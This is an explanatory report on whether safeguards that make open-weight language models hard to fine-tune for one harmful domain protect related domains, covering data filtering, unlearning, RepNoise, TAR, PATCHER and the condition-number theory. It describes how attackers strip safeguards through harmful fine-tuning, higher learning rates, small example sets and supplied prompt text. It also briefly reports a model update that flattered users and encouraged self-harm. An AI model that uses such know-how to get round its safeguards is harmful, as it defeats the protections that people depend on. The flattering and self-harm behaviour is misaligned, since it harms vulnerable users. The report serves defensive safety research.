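# Does making a model hard to fine-tune for one harmful domain protect it in related domains?

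## The question and the terms it needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does with an input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and alter it. People usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarize its notes, but someone else might fine-tune the same model to help with weapons, and the developer can't stop them once the weights are public. Several research groups therefore try to modify the weights before release so that fine-tuning for a harmful purpose becomes slow and expensive.

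In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications) from the training text, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. They then tested the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The models are online, so anyone could download one and fine-tune it on the chemistry of poisons, which the researchers did not set out to filter. Would the biology safeguard make the chemistry any harder to teach?

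In this example, biology is the protected domain (A) because the developer used biology data to build the safeguard. Chemistry is the attack domain (B) because someone later fine-tunes the model on it. Both are restricted domains if the developer wants nobody to fine-tune the model for either.

Developers need an answer because they can work only on domains they have thought of and have data for. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in two domains, biology and cybersecurity. Each further domain needs its own data, which is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues took the 24,453 documents in their attack text from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Even those documents are only a fairly harmless stand-in for the hazardous material. For some harms, such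 as fraud, examples are hard to find, and a collection of them could help criminals. It is also not obvious where a domain ends, because much of the knowledge has ordinary uses too.

Developers also cannot undo mistakes in open-weight releases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update of GPT-4o and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Some developers have nonetheless cited training-data filtering to justify releasing weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). But *A Safe Path to Open Weights*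 (2026), from Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight model Inkling, more cautiously describes reducing dangerous specialized knowledge as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### How training changes a model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The loss is a measure of the error, normally minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the model gave it 50%, the loss is 0.69; if it gave it 1%, the loss is 4.6. At each training step a program works out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss on a handful of examples, and then moves all the weights slightly in that direction:

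θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the list of slopes that gives the direction of the weight update. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. If it is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the model loses abilities it had.

Pretraining repeats this step over a large body of text, which was 550 billion tokens for O'Brien and colleagues. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the finished weights, using far less text. Their fine-tuning attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining.

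The learning rate used in a fine-tuning attack matters a good deal when judging a safeguard. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) attacked a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the attack, a classifier that scores answers for harmfulness gave the model 0.05. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful questions and answers raised the score to 0.47, and doubling the learning rate with the same examples raised it to 0.73. A safeguard that withstands the attack at the lower learning rate may still fail at the higher one, which requires nothing more from the attacker.

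A model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called activations. These activations are the model's internal representation of the text. Two subjects can share parts of a representation even when no document discusses both, so one would look for a connection between biology and chemistry in the activations.

In this report, suppression means any training step or choice of data that makes a model less able or willing to do tasks in a domain. One form is removing documents about the domain before pretraining. Another is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or behaviour.

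### The attacker and the four conditions

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do. The relevant one here comes from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024). The attacker has the model's weights, a set of harmful prompts paired with the desired answers, and enough training steps to fine-tune the model but not to train a comparable one from scratch. The defender decides what counts as harmful and can act only before the model is released.

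People do this in practice. In February 2024 the group searched Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found 267 text-generation models with the term "uncensored" alone. Some of the altered models they found were made with methods their framework leaves out, such as merging two models' weights or training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A safeguard could pass every test in the framework and still fail against these methods.

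Rosati and colleagues call a model immunized when it meets four conditions. Here, M is the original model, M* is the protected model, and M*[t] is the protected model after t steps of harmful fine-tuning.

To define resistance, the defender picks a measure of harmfulness f and a highest acceptable value φ. Under strong resistance, f(M*[t]) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, the model eventually exceeds φ, and the defender tries to make this take more training than the attacker can carry out. Only weak resistance is possible at present. As Casper and colleagues put it, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. The useful quantity is therefore fine-tuning resistance, meaning how much more data or computation an attacker needs to reach a set level in a domain, compared with an unprotected model.

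Stability means that the protected model performs harmless tasks about as well as the original. Formally, g(M*[0], D_ref) ≈ g(M[0], D_ref), where g measures capability, D_ref is a reference set of tasks, and M*[0] and M[0] are the protected and original models.

Trainability means others can still fine-tune the model for permitted purposes. If the original model needs t₂ steps to learn a harmless task and the protected model needs t₁, the difference |t₁ − t₂| should stay within a small tolerance ε. The group treats this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from attackers. They still want it, partly because people with harmless projects would otherwise have a reason to break the safeguard.

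A small demonstration in their appendix shows why trainability should be checked. They trained the Llama 2 chat model to do badly on harmful answers while still producing refusals, and GPT-4 rated its answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The protected model scored 1.22 after 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the same as the original model before any attack. But the protected model could not learn a harmless task either (turning sentences about video games into structured data), and by the fiftieth step of the attack its replies to harmful questions had decayed into strings of "a" and "the". Such replies would get a low harmfulness rating even though the model had stopped giving usable answers. Testers therefore need a harmless control, an unrelated permitted task used to check that the model can still learn at all. The defence was also fragile, since the attack succeeded at a higher learning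 rate.

The remaining condition is generalization. A defender will almost never have the exact examples an attacker will use, so a safeguard built with one set of harmful data has to resist fine-tuning on a set that shares none of its examples. Rosati and colleagues distinguish two versions. Generalization is in-domain when the attacker uses new samples from the same domain, such as toxic text other than the toxic text the defender trained against. It is cross-domain when the attacker's data comes from a different domain, such as harmful questions and answers when the defender worked with toxic text. They write that there is "an open question about what can be realistically expected from immunization methods" in cross-domain generalization.

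They do propose a modest first test using BeaverTails, a widely used collection of harmful questions and answers sorted into 14 categories, including animal abuse and violent crime. A researcher could leave one category out when building the safeguard and then attack with it. They classify this as cross-domain generalization. But in *Representation Noising*, their later paper introducing the RepNoise safeguard, they describe resistance to unseen subsets of harm as holding only when those subsets come from the same distribution as the attack data. Researchers can draw the boundaries between domains differently, so a reader learns more from the two datasets behind a result than from its label.

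### Spillover and carry-over

Suppressing biology in a model could affect chemistry in two ways. The model might become worse at chemistry, which would be an example of spillover, meaning lower performance in a domain other than the protected one, measured before any fine-tuning. It might also become harder to fine-tune for chemistry. This would be carry-over, which is fine-tuning resistance in one domain that comes from a safeguard built only with data from another.

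Spillover can be large when carry-over is small, and vice versa, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an unprotected model scores 60% on a chemistry test and reaches 80% after 200 steps of fine-tuning. If the biology safeguard lowers the starting score to 45% but the model still reaches 80% after 220 steps, there is a lot of spillover but hardly any carry-over, and an attacker is barely slowed. If the model still starts at 60% but needs 5,000 steps to reach 80%, there is carry-over without spillover, and the attacker has much more work to do.

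Spillover and carry-over are easy to confuse because scores at release are usually the only ones available. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports of most leading open-weight models don't mention tests in which someone tampers with the weights. They also list as an unsolved problem whether filtering one domain substantially affects abilities in another in unintended ways. That question is about spillover, and answering it would not tell us whether there is carry-over.

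A recent experiment shows that a model can score poorly in a domain at release and still have little resistance to fine-tuning in that domain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences by filling in hidden parts. The resulting models were clearly worse on viral proteins but kept most of their performance on other proteins, so there was little spillover. Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed viral families then restored the lost performance, at a cost of about 80 dollars in computing time even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. If a marked drop at release provides so little resistance in the protected domain itself, a drop in a neighbouring domain is poor evidence that the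 neighbouring domain is safe.

Carry-over adds protection without extra work when the related domain is also restricted, but it is a failure of trainability when the related domain is one the developer wants people to pursue, such as vaccine research.

### Unwilling or unable

A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it refuses or because it lacks the information. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of what happens inside such models, say that this training displaces harmful capabilities without replacing them. An attacker then only has to remove the refusal, which can take very few examples. The attacks surveyed in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* include one that needed 100 question-and-answer pairs and others that removed GPT-4's safeguards through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service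 with as few as 15 harmful examples. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model.

One experiment in *Deep Ignorance* distinguishes missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The models trained on filtered text did no better on biology questions than before. Other models had been protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the activations harmful text produces. These models soon began to answer the biology questions again. The unrelated articles could not have taught them the biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

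Filtering training data protects against some harms better than others. Models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular facts. Their results are consistent with this conjecture.

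This distinction affects whether protection carries over to related domains. If a safeguard built against questions about violent crime also resists fine-tuning on questions about animal abuse, it may have strengthened a tendency to refuse that both categories share. That result would not be evidence about whether ignorance of biology slows the learning of chemistry. A method's name also doesn't establish which kind of suppression it achieves. Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge, but Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have repeatedly undone even the best methods. That is very little training for learning a technical subject from scratch, which suggests that much of the knowledge was never removed.

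## How the safeguards work and what each one changes

Developers have tried several ways to make harmful fine-tuning harder. They can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning before release and adjust the weights until the simulated attack fails. They can damage the activations that harmful text produces inside a finished model. If they are still training the model, they can remove the unwanted material from its training data or train the model against that material. These approaches change different things in a model, so if they protect a related domain at all, they would do so in different ways.

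Most of these safeguards also use a second set of data, often called retain data, that the model should keep handling well. The choice of retain data affects whether protection carries over to related domains. For example, a developer who protects biology and puts chemistry in the retain data is training against any effect on chemistry.

### Simulating the attacker's fine-tuning

SOPHON is a method for image classifiers and image generators. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, wanted fine-tuning in a restricted domain to cost at least as much as training a new model from scratch, while the released model stayed accurate on its original task. They write the two aims as one objective:

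minimize over θ: −E[L(φ(f_θ); D_A)] + μ · E[L(f_θ; D_S)]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, φ is a fine-tuning procedure that an attacker might use, D_A is data from the restricted domain, and D_S is data from the original task. E is an average over the data and, in the first term, over possible procedures. The first term has a minus sign, so minimizing it maximizes the loss after fine-tuning. The second term keeps the loss on the original task low, and μ sets the balance between the two terms.

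φ is a long series of training steps, and no formula gives its result, so SOPHON runs it. In the fine-tuning suppression loop, the program copies the model, picks a learning rate and batch size at random, and fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on images from the restricted domain. In some simulations it first resets the copy's final layer, as an attacker might. After every step it measures the copy's error on other images from the same domain, and it sums these errors. It then changes the original weights so that the next copy will do worse. Computing that change exactly would require tracing each weight's effect through all 50 steps, so Deng and colleagues use an approximation that ignores part of this effect and needs less computation.

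The suppression loop alone would damage the whole model, so it alternates with a normal training reinforcement loop, which takes an ordinary training step on the original data. By default the program runs each loop once, then repeats the pair 800 times.

Maximizing cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is the obvious way to make a classifier fail, but it is unstable. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the score for class i is ŷ_i − y_i, where ŷ_i is the predicted probability and y_i is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. In normal training, this slope shrinks as the model improves, so the updates settle down. When the loss is maximized, the slope for the right class grows as the model gets worse, from a size of 0.1 when the model gives that class a probability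 of 90% to 0.99 when it gives 1%. The updates keep getting stronger, and the loss has no upper limit. In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues show, the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number.

They propose two replacements whose slopes fade as the model gets worse. Inverse cross-entropy is −log(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the probability of the right class. Minimizing it lowers that probability, and the slope for the right class is simply ŷ, which falls towards zero along with it. The other replacement measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's answer and a uniform distribution:

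L = −(1/C) · Σ log(C · ŷ_j)

C is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all of them. The slope for each class is ŷ_j − 1/C, so it reaches zero and the updates stop once the model gives every class the same probability and is in effect guessing.

Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled images because it lowers the probability of the correct label, while the uniform loss needs only the images. Deng and colleagues give the example of face photographs. Inverse cross-entropy with race labels suppresses racial classification but can leave gender identification from the same photographs intact. The uniform loss, they argue, suppresses every classification task on those photographs.

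If they are right, the choice of loss would largely decide whether protection carries over between two tasks that use the same images. But they appear not to have tested this, and their direct comparison of the losses is about whether training stays stable. This is worth testing because a classifier can give uniform answers while its earlier layers still tell faces apart, and an attacker could attach a new final layer that uses their output. Resetting the final layer in some simulations should make this attack harder, but it doesn't show that the protection covers labels nobody simulated.

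For diffusion models, which generate images by predicting and removing noise, SOPHON uses a loss that drives the predicted noise towards zero. This loss also requires no labels.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, had already proposed simulating fine-tuning to block a task. They wanted an attacker to need more data or spend more on computing, ideally so much that starting from scratch would be preferable. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a BERT-style model, a type of language model often used to classify text, from learning to identify gender, while it could still learn to classify professions. Simpler methods that tried to hide the unwanted information without simulating fine-tuning did little to increase the data or computing an attacker would need. If the block had spread to the profession task, that would have counted as a failure. The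 experiment suggests that a developer can sometimes separate two tasks within one model.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the approach to large language models. Their method, TAR, begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. The program then samples several fine-tuning attacks, applies each to the current model, and measures how well the safeguard has survived. It averages the resulting gradients and combines them with a gradient that protects other abilities:

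minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss after an attack, and the two λ values weight the terms. L_retain combines the usual language-modelling loss on retain data with a penalty if the model's activations on that data move away from what they were when TAR began.

Tamirisa and colleagues also had trouble with reversed cross-entropy. The model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply during the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the loss soon came back down. For dangerous knowledge, they switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Maximizing entropy eventually kept the simulated attacker from making progress at any step. Like SOPHON's uniform loss, entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. The refusal version of TAR instead uses a loss that rewards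 the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

These methods change the weights an attacker starts from so that it is unproductive to fine-tune along the paths that the simulated attacks follow. Protection could therefore extend to a second domain if fine-tuning there would move the weights along similar paths. The objectives do not require this, because the simulated attacks use only data from the protected domain.

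The simulations also need to be long enough. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to give safe answers with both the current weights θ and the altered weights θ + δ. TAR computes new attacks for every update, but PATCHER reuses the same δ for 1,000 updates, which makes long simulations practical. Protection was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and improved little after that. Since PATCHER trains the model to keep giving safe answers, any protection in another domain would probably come from refusals that are harder to remove.

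### Damaging the internal representation

Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise to remove the information that fine-tuning would otherwise recover. Its loss has three terms:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, so minimizing it preserves the model's normal behaviour. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training makes those answers less likely. The noise term measures how much the activations on harmful answers differ from random noise, and training reduces that difference. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

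RepNoise uses 10,000 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. The program applies the ascent and noise terms at every layer but leaves out the words that the two versions share, mainly the question. RepNoise therefore targets the representation of a harmful answer more than that of its subject. This makes it a doubtful guide to what would happen with technical knowledge, where the developer wants to suppress the subject itself.

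The noise term addresses a weakness of ascent. A model can become unlikely to produce a harmful answer while its activations still contain the information needed to produce one, and fine-tuning then only has to reconnect that information to the output. After one of Rosati and colleagues' attacks, the harmfulness score was 0.73 for the unprotected model, 0.64 for RepNoise without the noise term, and 0.10 for RepNoise with it. They also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless inputs using the model's activations. It did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original, which suggests that RepNoise had removed some information. They also give a mathematical argument that training is less likely to reach harmful weights when activations reveal little about harmful inputs. They omit several terms from the underlying theory, so the experiments are better evidence than the argument.

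The safeguard was rebuilt with some of the model's 32 layers kept fixed, to find where the protection is. The table gives the harmfulness scores after three attacks, where lower is better.

| Layers kept fixed | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, learning rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None (full RepNoise) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
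| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RepNoise gave no protection when the earliest layers were frozen. Freezing the middle layers weakened it against the two stronger attacks, and freezing layers 20–31 made almost no difference. Oddly, freezing only the last layer let the 10,000-example attack succeed, although freezing a whole block that includes this layer did not. Any single result is therefore weak evidence, but the result for the earliest layers is the same in all three attacks.

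The protected model scored almost the same as the original on general tests and learned harmless tasks just as well, even though the safeguard changes early layers, which process text on every subject. The changes seem to matter mainly for text like the harmful answers in the training data. Protection built on harmful questions did not extend to toxic text.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that test expert knowledge close to what a weapons-maker would need. RMU uses a "forget" set of text from the target domain and a retain set. It changes a few neighbouring layers so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a random vector, while text from the retain set produces the same activations as before. The loss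 can be written as:

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation that text x produces at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the activation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets the length of the vector. The first term pushes activations on target-domain text towards this random vector, and the second keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, is similar, but it turns harmful activations perpendicular to their original direction instead of pushing them towards one random vector.

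RMU can affect a second domain if text from that domain produces activations like those of the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes such methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features the target shares with knowledge the developer wants to keep. The retain data limits the damage only where it covers the shared features. Developers have to test the neighbouring domains to find out how far the change extends. They can't tell by inspecting the weights because the changes RMU makes are not interpretable, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out.

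### Acting during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their pretraining data in stages to reduce computation. They used a language model to extract key terms from documents on dual-use biology, then searched the pretraining data for documents that contained two or more of them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the data without further checks. A small classifier then identified which of the remaining documents were actually about the unwanted topics. This classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

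They also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough of the key terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. A term such as "pathogen" is common in ordinary medicine and biology, so such a filter also removes some material from neighbouring subjects. This is the most direct way filtering could protect a second domain, since the model has less knowledge of that domain to build on when someone fine-tunes it. Whether this loss is enough to slow an attacker depends on how much the model learns from the remaining documents.

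A developer can also filter individual words. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses token filtering, a method from earlier work by Rathi and Radford. The program replaces medical words with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict them, but keeps the rest of the document. This should leave more of the neighbouring subjects intact than removing whole documents, so it may also protect them less.

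Filtering gives a model no training signal about the unwanted material, so Glarou and Jaggi added suppression steps, which change the weights to raise the model's loss on that material. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used a classifier to rank documents by medical content, removed the highest-ranking 20% of the data, measured in tokens, and trained the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one suppression step on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. In most of their experiments, the learning rate for this step was five times the ordinary one.

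The same reversed loss caused problems for Deng and colleagues and for Tamirisa and colleagues, but it worked here. In the smallest model, it balanced resistance and general performance better than six alternatives, some of which aimed for uniform predictions. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pretraining supplies the useful signal while suppression only has to oppose the medical predictions. The 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps probably also keep the loss from diverging, although Glarou and Jaggi did not isolate this effect.

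Training programs use running averages of past gradients to decide how to update each weight. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model became far worse at biology and seemed to lose much more of its knowledge of medicine as well. But a few steps of fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the extra loss in medicine. A developer would have seen large spillover and a safeguard that looked stronger but was no more resistant to fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages in their main experiments.

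Interleaved suppression can affect another domain because the two share features or because the classifier mislabels documents. If the classifier mistakes a chemistry document for a medical one, the model loses that document from its training data and may also train against it. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that suppression early in pretraining may also damage neighbouring subjects by disturbing shared features, because the model may not yet have developed distinct representations for medicine and related fields.

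O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether training a model on false information obstructs learning. They had a language model rewrite their biology documents to contain errors, then mixed these into the later part of training. At best, this made the filtered models slightly slower to learn biology, and it often improved their scores on the biology questions. They suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess the answers.

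### How well the safeguards have held up

A safeguard that fails quickly in its own domain is unlikely to do much in a neighbouring one. Papers that introduce safeguards for use after pretraining often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. These claims have not held up when other groups tested them, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

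TamperBench is a set of tools for testing safeguards under the same conditions. Hossain and colleagues applied nine types of attack to 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For each model and attack, they tried up to 40 settings and picked the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack could count as successful even if it damaged the model so badly that its answers were useless. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

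They then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A protected model released by TAR's developers did somewhat better, but its general-knowledge score was only 0.18, against 0.45 for the unprotected model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it damaged unrelated abilities and resisted fine-tuning poorly.

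These results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. When Hossain and colleagues used a much weaker attack and tuned a defence called Booster against it, harmfulness on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or above for every defence they tuned this way. A developer who reports only the weaker test could make a safeguard look effective when it would barely slow a determined attacker.

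TamperBench did not include RepNoise, but Tamirisa and colleagues found in their comparisons that it lacked robustness. Its developers acknowledge that it is fragile. A higher learning rate defeated it, and some attacks it had otherwise resisted succeeded when only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, was changed. With some methods of updating the weights, prolonged fine-tuning also brought a classifier protected by SOPHON to slightly higher accuracy than training from scratch, though this took about ten times the effort.

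PATCHER's results are more encouraging. After harmful fine-tuning on data similar to that used to build the safeguard, a PATCHER-protected model with 1.5 billion weights gave harmful answers to 18% of the prompts in one test, compared with 56% for ordinary safety training and 91% for TAR. The protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. These results come from PATCHER's own developers, and TAR's history is a reason not to rely on them until other groups have tested PATCHER.

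Methods that act during pretraining have generally done better at resisting fine-tuning on the suppressed knowledge. TamperBench doesn't show how much better, because Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards meant to make models refuse. The filtered biology models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, undoing interleaved suppression took about two million tokens of medical fine-tuning, about 20 times the 100,000 needed to undo filtering alone, though both amounts are small.

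That seems to conflict with the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment, but the two groups measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer questions about a narrower body of specialized knowledge. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of a field long before it learns the facts, so a claim about resistance is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured. The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues quickly regained what filtering had removed, which is another reason not to treat the biology result as typical.

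Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, however well the model resists fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection against several kinds of attack. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

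## What makes two domains related inside a model

For this question, two domains are related when a model uses the same weights for both. Researchers have described this overlap mathematically in several ways, the simplest of which predicts how suppressing domain A changes performance in domain B at release. Predicting how quickly someone could later fine-tune the model in B is much harder.

### Overlapping gradients

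Suppose a developer suppresses A by gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on A. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on A and g_B the gradient of the loss on B. After one small step with learning rate η, the loss on B has changed by about

ΔL_B ≈ η · ⟨g_A, g_B⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the same changes to the weights raise both losses, the inner product is positive and the model gets worse at B along with A. If the gradients are at right angles, performance on B stays roughly the same, and if they point in opposite directions, suppressing A makes the model better at B.

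*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) turns this into a diagnostic called the G-effect, which tracks the inner product between the unlearning gradient and the gradient of a performance measure during training. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the rule to study what happens when a developer targets only part of a subject for unlearning. They took a model that had memorized facts about invented authors and chose 20 of those authors. For each one, they used gradient ascent to suppress five facts and left five other memorized facts untargeted.

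After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 for the targeted facts. It had fallen to 0.624 for other facts about the same authors and to 0.658 for facts about completely different authors. Suppressing some facts about an author therefore affected other facts about that author only slightly more than it affected facts about different authors. The inner products showed the same pattern.

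*UIPE* (2025) found that unlearning a fact also weakened related facts, at least until late in the process. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the paper explains it by the same rule. A step along one fact's gradient is also partly a step along another's if the angle between them is small enough. The two results are compatible if some related facts have similar gradients and others don't. A developer who wants to predict spillover should therefore compute the gradients instead of relying on subject categories.

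Spillover can also occur between domains with no particular relation. When Kim and colleagues expanded the list of targets to include facts the model had never learned, the probability of the right answer for unrelated authors fell further, to 0.412. The gradients for these unknown facts overlapped broadly with the gradients for everything the model was supposed to keep. A developer who suppresses material that the model barely knows could see performance drop in many other domains and wrongly conclude that they are all closely related to the target.

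### Why the rule does not predict carry-over

Kim and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic for predicting which datasets a single training step will affect, and in which direction. Whether protection carries over to domain B depends on many later steps, which someone else takes using data from B.

A short calculation shows what is missing. The first fine-tuning step on B lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of B's gradient, measured at the protected weights. After one suppression step on A, that gradient is approximately

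g_B + η · H_B g_A

H_B, the Hessian of the loss on B, describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how much each slope changes when each weight moves. The inner product of g_A and g_B contains no information about curvature, so it isn't enough to predict how fast the model will learn B.

Raising the loss on B may make the first steps of fine-tuning faster. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, the slope is steeper higher up the side, so a model that suppression has pushed up there slides back quickly. This may partly explain why, in one version of Glarou and Jaggi's method, a few steps of fine-tuning reversed nearly all the extra loss in medicine.

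The attacker's choice of data also matters, because it affects which weights fine-tuning can change. In a linear layer, the gradient for each weight includes the activation that feeds into it, so a weight stays where the developer left it if the fine-tuning data never activate that input. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to score unlearned models without running a fine-tuning attack. The score is high when unlearning has mainly changed weights that are more important for the forgotten data than for the retained data. Across 30 unlearned models, the score's rank correlation with the amount of knowledge that fine-tuning brought back was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The overall distance the weights had moved was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.36.

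Chen and colleagues measured recovery of the unlearned material but did not test a neighbouring domain. Their reasoning implies that changing a weight to protect domain A can slow learning in domain B only if the model uses that weight to process B's data. But training on those data can then also repair the weight.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) shows that the better of two unlearning methods can depend on the fine-tuning data. It compares RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector, with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to disfavour the answers it should forget. After further training on the forgotten subject, the RMU model recovered slightly more of its lost performance than the NPO model, with scores of 0.79 and 0.69. After training on school mathematics, it recovered much less, with 0.32 against 0.60. Neither attack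 tests whether protection carries over to related domains, because the benchmark measured knowledge of the forgotten subject both times.

### The condition number

Curvature affects how fast fine-tuning goes, so a theory of carry-over needs to explain how protecting domain A changes the curvature for domain B. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) works out the mathematics for linear probing, a simplified attack in which the attacker keeps the model's features fixed and trains only a new final layer. The paper considers one harmful task and one permitted task, but the same equations apply to two restricted domains.

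Imagine the loss as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The learning rate has to be low enough to avoid overshooting on the steep sides, and at that rate the weights creep along the floor. The condition number κ measures this imbalance. It is the largest singular value of the Hessian divided by the smallest, σ_max/σ_min, which here means the strongest curvature in any direction divided by the weakest. For gradient descent with a fixed learning rate on a suitably bowl-shaped loss, a standard result is

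‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − σ_min/σ_max)^t · ‖w₀ − w*‖²

w₀ is the new layer's starting weights, w_t its weights after t steps, and w* the best possible weights. If κ is 1, the factor in brackets is zero and a single step reaches w*. If κ is 100, the bound guarantees only that each step removes 1% of the remaining squared error.

Zheng and colleagues assume that the features are a linear function of the input, xᵀθ, and that the attacker minimizes squared error. The Hessian for the new layer is then, up to a constant factor,

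H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

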